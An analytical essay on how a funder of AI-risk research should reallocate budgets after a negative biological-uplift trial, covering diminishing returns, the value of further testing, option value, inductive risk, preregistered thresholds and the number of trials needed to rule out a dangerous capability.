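After the Active Site trial, the median forecast of outbreak risk fell by a third. Even for a funder who agrees with that forecast, the right cut to biosecurity research could be larger or smaller than a third, because it also depends on how much the last part of the budget was achieving and how much the same money would achieve elsewhere. In the example below, one fall in risk justifies a cut of between 13% and 48%.

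### Making the last dollar do equal good everywhere

Suppose a funder divides $10 million a year among research on three threats: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted hacking, and AI systems that escape human control. Each area has a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \text{probability of the threat} \times \text{loss if it happens} \times \text{how far research can reduce it}$$

An area with weight $w$ that receives $x$ dollars does $w f(x)$ of good. The function $f$ rises with spending but gets flatter (diminishing returns), because researchers tend to do the most promising projects first. The last dollar spent in the area does $w f'(x)$ of good, where $f'$ is the slope of $f$.

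If the last dollar does more good in hacking than in biology, the funder should move a dollar from biology to hacking. Each move narrows the gap, because hacking uses up its best remaining projects and biology gives up its worst. The funder can't improve the allocation any further once the last dollar does equal good in every area:

$$w_1 f'(x_1) = w_2 f'(x_2) = w_3 f'(x_3)$$

The simplest curve is logarithmic, meaning each doubling of an area's budget adds the same amount of good. Its slope is $1/x$, so $w/x$ must be the same for every area, and each area's share of the money equals its share of the total weight.

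Suppose the weights are 30 for biology, 40 for hacking and 30 for loss of control. Biology gets 30% of the budget, or $3 million. A negative finding then cuts biology's weight to 20. The total weight is now 90, so biology's share falls to 22%, or $2.2 million. That is a 26% cut, although the weight fell by a third. The budget falls by less than the weight because the money taken from biology has to go to hacking and loss of control, where each extra dollar does a little less than the one before.

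A finding about novices should lower only the part of biology's weight that comes from novices. If biology has a weight of 30, half of it from novices, and the probability that models help novices falls from 30% to 11%, the novices' half falls proportionally from 15 to 5.5. The total weight then falls to 20.5.

### Why the returns curve matters as much as the finding

Returns may diminish faster or more slowly than logarithmic returns do. If the slope of $f$ is $x^{-\gamma}$, the equal-good rule gives each area a share proportional to $w^{1/\gamma}$. Logarithmic returns are the case $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 2$, returns diminish faster, and each doubling of spending halves the remaining possible gain. With $\gamma = 1/2$, they diminish more slowly, and each doubling increases the good done by about 41%.

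| Returns | Share proportional to | Biology's share before | Share after | Cut in its budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminish faster | square root of weight | 32% | 27% | 13% |
| Logarithmic | weight | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| Diminish more slowly | square of weight | 26% | 14% | 48% |

If returns diminish fast, even a small cut to the biology budget reaches projects that are too good to lose, so the funder should stop early. If they diminish slowly, the weakest funded project is barely better than the best unfunded one, and the funder has to cut much further before the last dollar spent on biology does as much good as the last dollar spent on hacking.

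Biology's new share ranges from 14% to 27% depending on the choice of curve. Under logarithmic returns alone, its new weight would have to range from about 11 to about 26 to produce the same spread. A funder who carefully estimates how far the finding should lower the risk can therefore still get the budget wrong by assuming a curve without thinking about it.

These cuts assume that the $10 million must stay within the three areas. If the funder has other uses for the money that are as good as the last dollar spent was before the finding, the cuts should be larger, at 18%, 33% and 56%. Cutting the budget by exactly a third is therefore right only if returns are logarithmic and the funder has such a use for the money.

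### What is known about returns to research

The best argument for the logarithmic curve starts from ignorance. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a problem that researchers will solve once they have spent some amount on it, when nobody knows that amount even to the nearest factor of ten. If the cost is equally likely to have any order of magnitude between $a$ and $b$, then

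$$P(\text{solved after spending } z) = \frac{\ln(z/a)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

For a problem that might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion to solve, each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $256 million to $512 million, so the value of one more dollar is proportional to $1/z$, where $z$ is the amount already spent.

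The argument fails when part of the cost is known. Half of the $1.9 million spent on the Active Site trial would not have produced half of the answer. In the table's last row, biology gets about $1.4 million, which wouldn't pay for one such trial in a year. When a programme has a minimum useful size, the relevant comparison is between keeping it whole and closing it.

Cotton-Barratt derives roughly the same curve for a whole field by assuming that the difficulty of its problems varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with their importance. Drug research provides some evidence for this curve. New drugs have been approved at a fairly steady rate in the United States while research spending grew exponentially, as expected if returns are logarithmic, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that there may be other reasons. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that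 the number of first-rate contributors to a field grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in new ones.

Research on AI and biology is new. If the square root applies to it, the table's last row is the relevant one, and the field's budget should change more in response to evidence than an older field's. The evidence for the square root is thin, however, because a count of leading contributors is a rough measure of progress.

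Data on grants also suggest that returns diminish fairly slowly. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* estimates that a 10% rise in a lead researcher's total funding increases publications by about 3.3% and lowers their quality by about 1.1%. If risk reduction grew with spending as the number of publications does, biology's share would fall from 28% to 18%. But publications are a poor proxy for safety, and the drop in quality suggests that returns diminish faster than the count implies.

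In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still listed as an open question how best to allocate money across projects of different risk, stage and field, so funders will have to guess. For a young field, the range from logarithmic to square-root returns seems the most defensible. Biology's share after the finding would be 22% with logarithmic returns and 14% with square-root returns.

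### When the danger is later than feared

A negative finding about today's models often means a danger will come later, which may make slow research more valuable. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive within five years, a 30% chance that it will arrive later, and a 20% chance that it never will. A negative finding lowers the 50% to 30%. If the finding doesn't help distinguish "later" from "never", their probabilities keep the same ratio and rise to 42% and 28%.

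The chance that the danger ever arrives has dropped from 80% to 72%, which is a reason to spend slightly less overall. But the expected value of a project that takes five years to produce results has risen by 40%, because such a project is useful only if the danger comes after that. Work that helps only if the danger arrives early has lost 40% of its expected value.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks people who work on the risks of advanced AI undervalue slow work, such as founding a research field, completing a doctorate or training students. He puts the chance of AI transforming the world within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline.

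In an earlier essay on timing, Ord argued that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades too early, because it may address the wrong risk or use the wrong tools. Work that adds people to a field or improves its direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. A funder who learns that a danger is further off than expected should therefore favour training and general methods over detailed defences against one model's abilities.

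The best counterargument is that early dangers get less attention in total. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, sets out the value of a little extra work on a problem as

$$\text{value} \propto \frac{\text{probability of facing the problem} \times \text{relevance of work done now}}{\text{total work before the deadline}}$$

The division comes from logarithmic returns. If a danger arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra person makes more difference. In the funder's case, suppose a later danger would attract three times as much work before its deadline, and work done now is equally relevant to both. Before the finding, an extra dollar aimed at the early danger did five times as much good as one aimed at the later danger. Afterwards it still does about twice as much, so the finding strengthens the case for slow work but doesn't make it the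 better choice.

Cotton-Barratt collected colleagues' estimates for two scenarios, in which advanced AI arrives within 20 years or in the 50 years after that. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these figures makes extra work on the early problem about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the later one. A second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, instead made work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. The estimates varied so much that the first model's ratio is about an eighth using everyone's lowest figures and about 150 using their highest. The form of the calculation is more useful than its result, and Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could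 change the conclusions substantially.

A later danger can also justify more spending in total. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) calculates what share of its income a society should spend to reduce a one-off risk of extinction. For a 1% risk ten years away, he gets 15.8% of GDP a year. If the same risk is 20 years away, the yearly figure falls to 10.2%, but the total rises from about 1.6 years' GDP to about two. A government that learned it had 20 years instead of ten could cut this year's budget but should plan to spend for longer.

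A funder could also save the money until the danger is closer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models this choice for philanthropists concerned with advanced AI and argues that they should probably be spending more now.

### When one route closes

A finding that novices fail at lab work could raise the estimated risk from contract laboratories, even while it lowers the estimate for biology as a whole.

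Suppose biology's weight of 30 consists of 20 for novices who do their own bench work and 10 for novices who hire laboratories. A negative finding halves the weight for bench work to 10. Some would-be attackers switch to hiring laboratories, so that weight rises from 10 to 14. With logarithmic returns, research on hired laboratories rises from 10% to 15% of the whole budget, while biology's total share falls from 30% to 26%. Even if nobody switched, research on hired laboratories would get 11%, because the total weight would have fallen.

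A biosecurity team that asks to keep its whole budget by moving to the neighbouring problem is therefore asking for too much, though it has a good case for moving some of the money. It should also expect to return to the first problem, since better models may reopen the route. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* studies a related choice, in which a failure could mean either that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. The best strategy in Wu's model alternates between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones.

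Other funders' reactions can also be a reason to give a field more money. The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to give, often judges causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness is inversely proportional to total spending on a problem, as *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* sets out. Suppose all funders together were spending $3 million on biology when its weight was 30. If the weight falls to 20 and the others overreact, cutting total spending below $2 million, an extra dollar does more good than it did before the finding. A funder who sees this happening should give more.

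### The case for cutting

Keeping money on an unlikely threat leaves less for likelier ones. After the finding in the three-area example, the last dollar spent on biology does only two thirds as much good as the last dollar spent on hacking or loss of control. People in those two fields also have projects waiting for funding, but they are rarely present when a biology programme defends its budget.

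The loss from leaving the budget unchanged grows with the gap between the current shares and the best ones. With logarithmic returns, keeping the shares at 30%, 40% and 30% after one negative finding is equivalent to losing 1.5% of the budget, about $150,000 of the $10 million, and dividing the rest correctly. If further findings cut biology's weight to 3 and the funder still changed nothing, the equivalent loss would be 20%, or $2 million a year.

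A funder who responds to bad news but never to good news does worse still. If five findings about biology each raise its weight by half and five each cut it by a third, they cancel out exactly. Together they show no change in the risk, so a weight that starts at 30 should end at 30. A funder who acts only on the alarming findings would end with a weight of 228 and give biology more than three quarters of the budget.

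Moving money also has costs. In a study of US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants for research on chosen topics, Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that a scientist would need about $4 million in funding to change the direction of their work by 30%. Grant winners did shift towards the chosen topics, but the effect faded after four to five years. A gain of $150,000 a year looks too small by comparison to justify asking established researchers to switch fields.

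The $4 million also pays for research, so not all of it is lost. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost by attracting more productive scientists. A funder can also change the balance between fields without moving any researcher, by letting some grants end on schedule and awarding the next ones in other fields. This is slower, but it suits a moderate fall in risk because it avoids most of the switching costs and reduces the danger of breaking up a team that would be expensive to rebuild. After a run of strong negative findings, when the waste is closer to $2 million, the funder should be willing to pay more to move faster.

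### Very large losses at small probabilities

People who want to keep a budget after a negative finding often point to the size of the possible loss. A one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people is eight million expected deaths, more than the official toll of Covid-19. By this argument, a finding that makes extinction ten times less likely still leaves a great deal to prevent.

In Jones's calculation, halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%, which is still very large. The calculation uses the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. It gives no weight to future generations. Jones thinks societies are very likely spending too little, and if so, a finding that halved the risk would lower the target without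 justifying a cut. The same is true of any underfunded area. If biology was getting 10% of the funder's budget when the right share was 30%, and the negative finding lowers that share to 22%, biology should still get more money.

At a risk of 0.1%, however, the best amount to spend in Jones's model is zero. This follows from the third part of the weight, how far work can reduce the threat. The model assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk, so when the risk is small enough, even the first dollar does more good elsewhere. The logarithmic curve always assigns some money to every threat, because its slope grows without limit as spending approaches zero. This is a flaw in the curve, so it doesn't justify keeping every programme open.

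Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why governments can't judge such threats one at a time. In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption. Preventing one is worth 40% if both threats exist, but only 33% if the other turns out not to exist, because people would then be richer and could better afford a loss. Good news about one catastrophe can therefore weaken the case for preventing another. This matters only for projects that are large compared with the whole economy, so a foundation with $10 million can ignore it.

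The main objection to letting huge losses dominate is that budgets become almost insensitive to evidence. Suppose a funder counts trillions of possible future people and so gives biology a weight of 3,000, against 70 for hacking and loss of control together. With logarithmic returns, biology gets 98% of the money. A finding that made the biological threat ten times less likely would still leave biology with 81%. No realistic trial could provide much stronger evidence than that, so the budget would depend almost entirely on how the funder chose to value the future.

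Shulman and Thornley make a related objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should count heavily in present decisions. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on it, because it would require reducing the risk of extinction even at the price of extreme sacrifices by everyone now alive. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Cost-benefit analysis is also the better basis for research budgets, because it treats the loss as finite, so the recommended budget can change when the probability of catastrophe does.

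The loss from a catastrophe is also easy to overestimate, because preventing one catastrophe secures the distant future only if nothing else destroys it. If other dangers carried a 20% risk of extinction every century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries, however well biosecurity researchers did their work.

Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. A trial of 153 people can help distinguish a 30% chance of dangerous help from a 10% chance, but it can't distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. If a research area's weight depends on that difference, the weight is almost entirely a guess.

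Large losses are easier to handle when a funder compares threats that could be equally bad. If engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI systems could both cause extinction, the value of the future multiplies both weights equally and doesn't affect the comparison. The funder then needs to estimate only how likely each threat is and how much research can do about it, and a negative finding can change both estimates.

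## When is it better to test again before cutting a programme?

For a funder who is unsure whether to cut a programme, another test makes sense only if some result would change the decision, and if the better decision would be worth the expense and delay of testing.

Suppose a programme costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million if the feared capability exists. Cutting it saves $10 million, but the expected loss is $200 million multiplied by the probability that the capability exists. Cutting is therefore right only if that probability is below 5%.

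At 6%, cutting the programme has an expected cost of 12, so the funder keeps it and pays 10. Now suppose the funder can first run a repeat test with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The test has a 10.1% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability to 53%, and the funder would keep the programme. It has an 89.9% chance of a negative result, which would lower the probability to 0.7%. The funder would then cut the programme and accept an expected loss of about 1.33. The expected cost with the test is

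$$0.101 \times 10 + 0.899 \times 1.33 \approx 2.2$$

The test is therefore worth up to 7.8. It is expected to save 9 on a programme that is probably unnecessary, but it also leaves the funder slightly more exposed to the danger, because it will sometimes miss a real capability. The expected loss from this is 1.2.

| Probability before the test | Value of a test with 90% power | Value of a test with 36% power |
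|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| 6% | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

A test is worth most when the funder's probability is close to the break-even point. At 40%, even the better test is worthless, because a negative result would lower the probability only to 6.6% and the funder would still keep the programme.

The 36% is the power that Hong and colleagues calculated for the Active Site trial, assuming AI access doubled the odds of success. If the units are millions of dollars, a repeat with that power would be worth $1.6 million to a funder at 6%, which is less than the $1.9 million that the original trial cost. Doubts about the design also lower a test's value. If there were a 20% chance that the better test's design could not reveal the capability, its value at 6% would fall from 7.8 to 5.9.

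### Why free evidence should never hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one that correctly reflects a small amount. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several earlier versions of the proof, including an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

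Let $H_i$ be the possible states of the world, $E_k$ the possible results of a test, and $u_{ij}$ the value of taking action $j$ in state $i$. Good's theorem states that

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

On the left, the decision-maker picks the best action for each result. On the right, they pick one action for all results. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. If a government gives each state the tax system that most raises its residents' total income, it will do at least as well as if it imposed a single system on the whole country. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the result, as in the 40% row of the table.

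Real funders often don't meet the theorem's conditions. Gathering the evidence must take no money or time and displace no other opportunities. It must also leave the danger itself unchanged. A published trial showing that AI helps novices make viruses could encourage someone to try, which is one reason to review such results before publication. Active Site had an advisory board assess the ethical risks of publishing its trial.

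The decision-maker must also respond correctly to the result. Suppose a funder puts the probability of danger at 10% and runs a test with 36% power, which comes out negative. The probability should fall only to 7%, so the funder should keep the programme. If the funder would instead take "no significant difference" to mean "no danger" and cut the programme, running the test raises the expected loss from 10 to 13.6, and the funder would be better off without it.

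Good also assumed that people have exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that his theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under existing theories of how such people should decide. A funder who can say only that the probability is "somewhere between 1% and 10%" therefore can't rely on the theorem, but calculating the value of a test at both ends of the range is still useful.

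Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample. Someone can look at an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions, but can judge the position only to within one place. They can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, neither bet is worth taking. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so the person can know in advance that looking will lead to a losing bet.

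The example depends on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Funders usually know what evidence a trial has produced, because they can read the published counts. The cost of the test and the risk of misreading it matter much more to them.

### When a closed programme takes time to restart

In the example so far, the test is instant. Suppose instead that it takes a year, and that the programme's costs and benefits are spread evenly over five years, so that the programme costs 2 a year and prevents a loss of 40 a year if the capability exists. The funder can keep the programme running during the test, or close it and reopen it if the result is positive. Reopening may take another year or two, because the funder has to hire and train a new team. During that time the funder pays the full cost and gets no protection.

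| Policy | Expected cost at 6% | Expected cost at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep for five years, no test | 10 | 10 |
| Close now, no test | 12 | 8 |
| Keep during the test, then follow the result | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Close during the test, reopen at once if positive | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Close during the test, reopen after one year | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Close during the test, reopen after two years | 8.5 | 5.8 |

These figures leave out the price of the test. At 6%, waiting a year reduces the test's value from 7.8 to 6.2, which still leaves a strong case for running it.

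The delay in reopening matters most when the probability is 4%, where the funder would close the programme if no test were possible. If the team could return immediately, the funder should also close it during the test. But if rebuilding takes a year, the funder should keep the programme running until the result arrives. Closing during the test is right only when the probability is below 5% with no delay, 2.6% with a one-year delay, or 1.8% with a two-year delay.

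Safeguards also take time to build. In the account that METR published, Righetti estimates that recent filters for dangerous questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so he argues that companies should build them before a trial shows they are needed.

### Option value

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about wilderness. A government that dams a valley can't restore it if people later value it more, but a government that waits can still build the dam. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the prospect of learning more adds to the value of preservation. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

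The OECD calls this extra value "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the action is hard to reverse, and the decision-maker can expect to learn something by waiting.

In the 4% case, keeping the programme for the test year is better than closing it. Keeping it costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 1.6, a shortfall of 0.4. But it also has an option value of 1.44, because it avoids the expected loss from the year without protection that would follow a positive result if the programme had closed.

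*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value differs from the value of information and can't exceed it. If no test is coming, or no result could change the decision, there is nothing to wait for. Hanemann also finds that some standard conclusions change when a decision-maker can take partial steps.

A funder can usually make a cut easier to reverse. Suppose a small core team costs a quarter as much as the full programme. The team prevents no harm itself, but it keeps the equipment and expertise, so the full programme can restart without the one-year delay. During the test year, the funder should keep the full programme if the probability is above about 3.8%, shrink it to the core team between 1.4% and 3.8%, and close it below 1.4%. A funder who doubts a cut should therefore usually make it smaller or slower than one who is confident, for example by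 letting temporary contracts end while keeping the people who would be hardest to replace.

### When waiting becomes an excuse

Keeping a team is also a commitment, because the money and staff time it uses this year can't go to research on hacking or loss of control, and a grant for specialised equipment is hard to recover. The OECD makes this point about policy costs in general, with fishing fleets as the usual example of an investment that is hard to convert to another use. If a rival project would be useful only in the next year or two, delaying it may be as irreversible as closing the biology team.

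New models appear every few months, so there is also always another test to wait for, and a programme's staff can honestly say each time that the last result is out of date. Option value justifies waiting only if the next result is likely enough to arrive. In the 4% case, suppose the funder will close the programme after a year if the promised test hasn't produced a result. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the test has at least a 28% chance of producing one in time. If staff have been promising a decisive trial for three years, the chance may well be lower than that.

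The decision also depends on the probability of danger. At 1%, keeping the full programme for a year costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 0.4. Option value adds only about 0.4, even with a one-year delay in reopening, so the funder should close the programme. The funder might regret the cut, but that is true of almost any cut, so it isn't enough reason to keep the programme.

### How sure should a funder be?

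The break-even point is 5% because keeping an unnecessary programme wastes 10, while cutting a necessary one loses 200 and saves 10. If the possible loss were 20 instead of 200, the funder could cut at any probability below 50%.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their scientific work. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

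A significance level chosen to limit false discoveries in journals can be a poor choice for a funder who fears missing a danger. The earlier trial, with 150 people per group, has 80% power with a 5% limit on false positives and about 50% power with a 0.5% limit. For the funder at 6%, the expected loss is about 3.4 with the 5% limit and 6.3 with the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 20% would increase the power to about 94% and lower the expected loss slightly, to 3.2.

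The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists make such judgements long before anyone accepts a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the 1990 review, in which seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote, and the result led Maine to relax its rules. Counting doubtful cases as harmless could lead to weak regulation and harm to the public, while counting them as cancer could impose unnecessary costs on industry.

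Uplift trials involve similar judgements. Researchers have to decide how much virus counts as success, and whether someone who requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA had a workable plan. In the Active Site trial, the second decision changed the number of people counted as having chosen correctly from 56 to 33.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who have to make them, rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might be strong enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children, so no single verdict of "safe" can suit both the vet and the doctor. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each can make their own decision.

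Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which requires a judgement about the evidence. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Douglas adds that a probability can't show the judgements that went into the data. Someone given only a tumour count wouldn't know how the pathologists had treated the doubtful slides.

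Jeffrey's advice is right for most of what a trial should report. Suppose a funder and a company deciding whether to release a model's weights both put the probability of danger at 3%. If the funder's break-even point is 5% and the company's is perhaps 1%, the funder should cut the programme and the company should hold the release. A verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" would mislead one of them. If the trial publishes its counts, each can work out its own answer, even if they started with different probabilities.

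But Douglas is right about the earlier choices. Researchers can't avoid choosing a sample size or a definition of success, so they should explain those choices and publish enough data for others to try different ones. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the account of the DNA assembly task because the laboratory notebooks still existed.

### What should a second study change?

A funder who wants another test can repeat the same design with more people, study another threat model or test newer AI systems. The best choice is the one most likely to change a decision.

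Repeating the Active Site design with more people would reduce the uncertainty caused by the small sample. The new trial would need about 880 people in all to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The original trial's 153 participants worked in morning and afternoon shifts, so a laboratory with the same capacity would need six eight-week rounds, or 48 weeks. By the end, the models tested in the first round would be out of date.

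Making success more common would be cheaper than recruiting so many people. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies and giving participants more time. If 30% of the internet group completed the core tasks instead of 6.6%, about 150 people per group would give the same 90% power. They also recommend recording progress step by step, since a count of successes misses people who nearly finished. The drawback is that someone who gets most of the way to making a virus is less dangerous than someone who makes one.

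A larger sample also can't fix a fault in the design. In the earlier example of a study with a possible hidden flaw, a second negative result from the same design lowered the funder's estimate only from 11% to 8%, while one from a study with unrelated possible flaws lowered it to about 3%. With a break-even point of 5%, the funder would keep the programme whatever the result of repeating the same design, so the repeat is worth nothing for this decision. The study with a different design is worth about 2.9.

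Studying another threat model is most useful when the people the first trial left out may pose the danger. Experts are the main group missing, but people with some laboratory experience would be easier to study next. They are closer to many realistic attackers than complete beginners are, and they should succeed more often, which would give the trial more statistical power. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped participants with more biology experience more than it helped the others. However, they could check this only for cell culture, and all their participants were near-beginners, so the result is weak evidence about trained biologists.

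Testing newer systems matters most for decisions about the next few years. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial with new models but the same tasks and number of people. The middle half of forecasts for the AI group ran from 6% to 7.5% in 2026 and from 8% to 15% in 2030. A repeat of the original size could detect a large jump but would probably miss gradual progress. If the true rate in 2030 were the median forecast of 11%, and the internet group's rate stayed at 6.6%, the trial would miss the difference about three times in four. It would almost certainly detect a rise from 5% to 25%, the result that led forecasters to roughly double their estimate of outbreak risk.

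When researchers repeat a trial with new models, it helps to keep the core tasks the same. Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit in computer-based tasks with models from about the same period as the Active Site trial, so the result can depend on the task even when the models are similar. If a second trial changed both the models and the tasks and found uplift, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Keeping the tasks the same would also let researchers compare the new results with the 2025 baseline, although changes in the participants or online resources would make the comparison rough.

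Funders must also decide how difficult the tests should be. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model danger as a single scale, on which $y$ is a model's true level and $y^*$ is the threshold that worries decision-makers. If the tests between those levels have a constant sensitivity $r$, the chance of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold is

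$$1 - e^{-r(y - y^*)}$$

A test with a sensitivity of 1 has a 63% chance of catching a model one unit past the threshold. Doubling the sensitivity raises this to 86%, and a model then reaches any given chance of detection at half the distance past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests near the current level of ability, which track progress, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a warning can be.

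The model leaves out false positives, and its single scale can't show that a system might help experts long before it helps novices. But the advice to divide the money fits the evidence on uplift. A sensible next step would be to test current models on the same core tasks, giving participants more time and training, and to start a smaller pilot with experienced people. A larger trial of the mid-2025 models would come last, because few decisions still depend on what those models can do.

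## Should risk thresholds be fixed before the result is known?

Someone has to decide what test result would be reassuring, and people who decide after seeing the data can nearly always find a standard that the result meets. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 of 100 attempts. With 95% confidence, that rules out a success rate above about 6.2%. If the company had set a limit of 5% beforehand, it would have to admit that the true rate could be above the limit. If nobody had set a limit, the company could announce that the rate was "well below 10%", and a critic could reply that 1% had always been the real worry.

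Companies and funders should fix their thresholds before the result is known. They can change a threshold later, but the new one should apply only to results nobody has seen yet.

### What to register

Preregistration can cover the analysis, the level that counts as dangerous, and the response.

The analysis includes the number of attempts, the tools the model gets and the scoring method. These choices can affect the score more than the model does. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research ability. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, but later recalculated it to allow several attempts at each task and got about 0.72.

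The dangerous level is harder to fix. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that capability thresholds can be abstract, and that turning one into a set of tests takes an enormous amount of threat modeling. Nobody can test directly whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, so testers must use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions. Most companies describe their thresholds in words. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Magic and xAI rely much more than other developers on benchmark scores, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. But a phrase such as "meaningful assistance" doesn't constrain decisions until someone specifies which test results would meet it.

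Researchers can register in advance their analysis and what level of risk counts as dangerous, but only the people who control the funding or the model's release can commit to a response. Outside forecasters recorded their expectations for the Active Site trial. Those forecasts made the result harder to explain away, but they didn't commit anyone to a decision.

### How many failures rule out a capability?

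Suppose a model's attempts at a task are independent, and a team wants to show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below $p_0$. If the rate were exactly $p_0$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row would be $(1-p_0)^n$. The team needs enough attempts to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

Ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 attempts without a success, ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The number of attempts needed is roughly three divided by the rate.

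A test that allows no successes often fails models that are safe by the team's own standard. A model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least once in 59 attempts about 45% of the time, and the team could then not show that the model's rate is below 5%. A longer test can allow a few successes.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to rule out 5% | Attempts needed to rule out 1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes the 5% test |
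|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row of the table in advance. With any single row, a model with a true success rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing. That chance rises to about 9% if the team plans 59 attempts, extends the test to 93 after one success, and extends it again to 124 after a second.

A team can check its results as it goes if it designs the test for that purpose. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test that updates the likelihood ratio between two success rates after each attempt. If the rates are 1% and 5%, each failure multiplies the evidence for 1% by about 1.04, and each success divides it by 5, which cancels out about 39 failures. Suppose the team accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model whose rate is 5%, and a 10% chance of failing to clear one whose rate is 1%. It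 clears the model when the evidence for the lower rate reaches 18 to 1, which takes 71 attempts if they all fail. It stops without clearing the model when the evidence for the higher rate reaches 9.5 to 1, for example after two successes in the first 25 attempts.

A fixed-length test needs 153 attempts, while the sequential version with the same error limits needs roughly 100 on average if the true rate is 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

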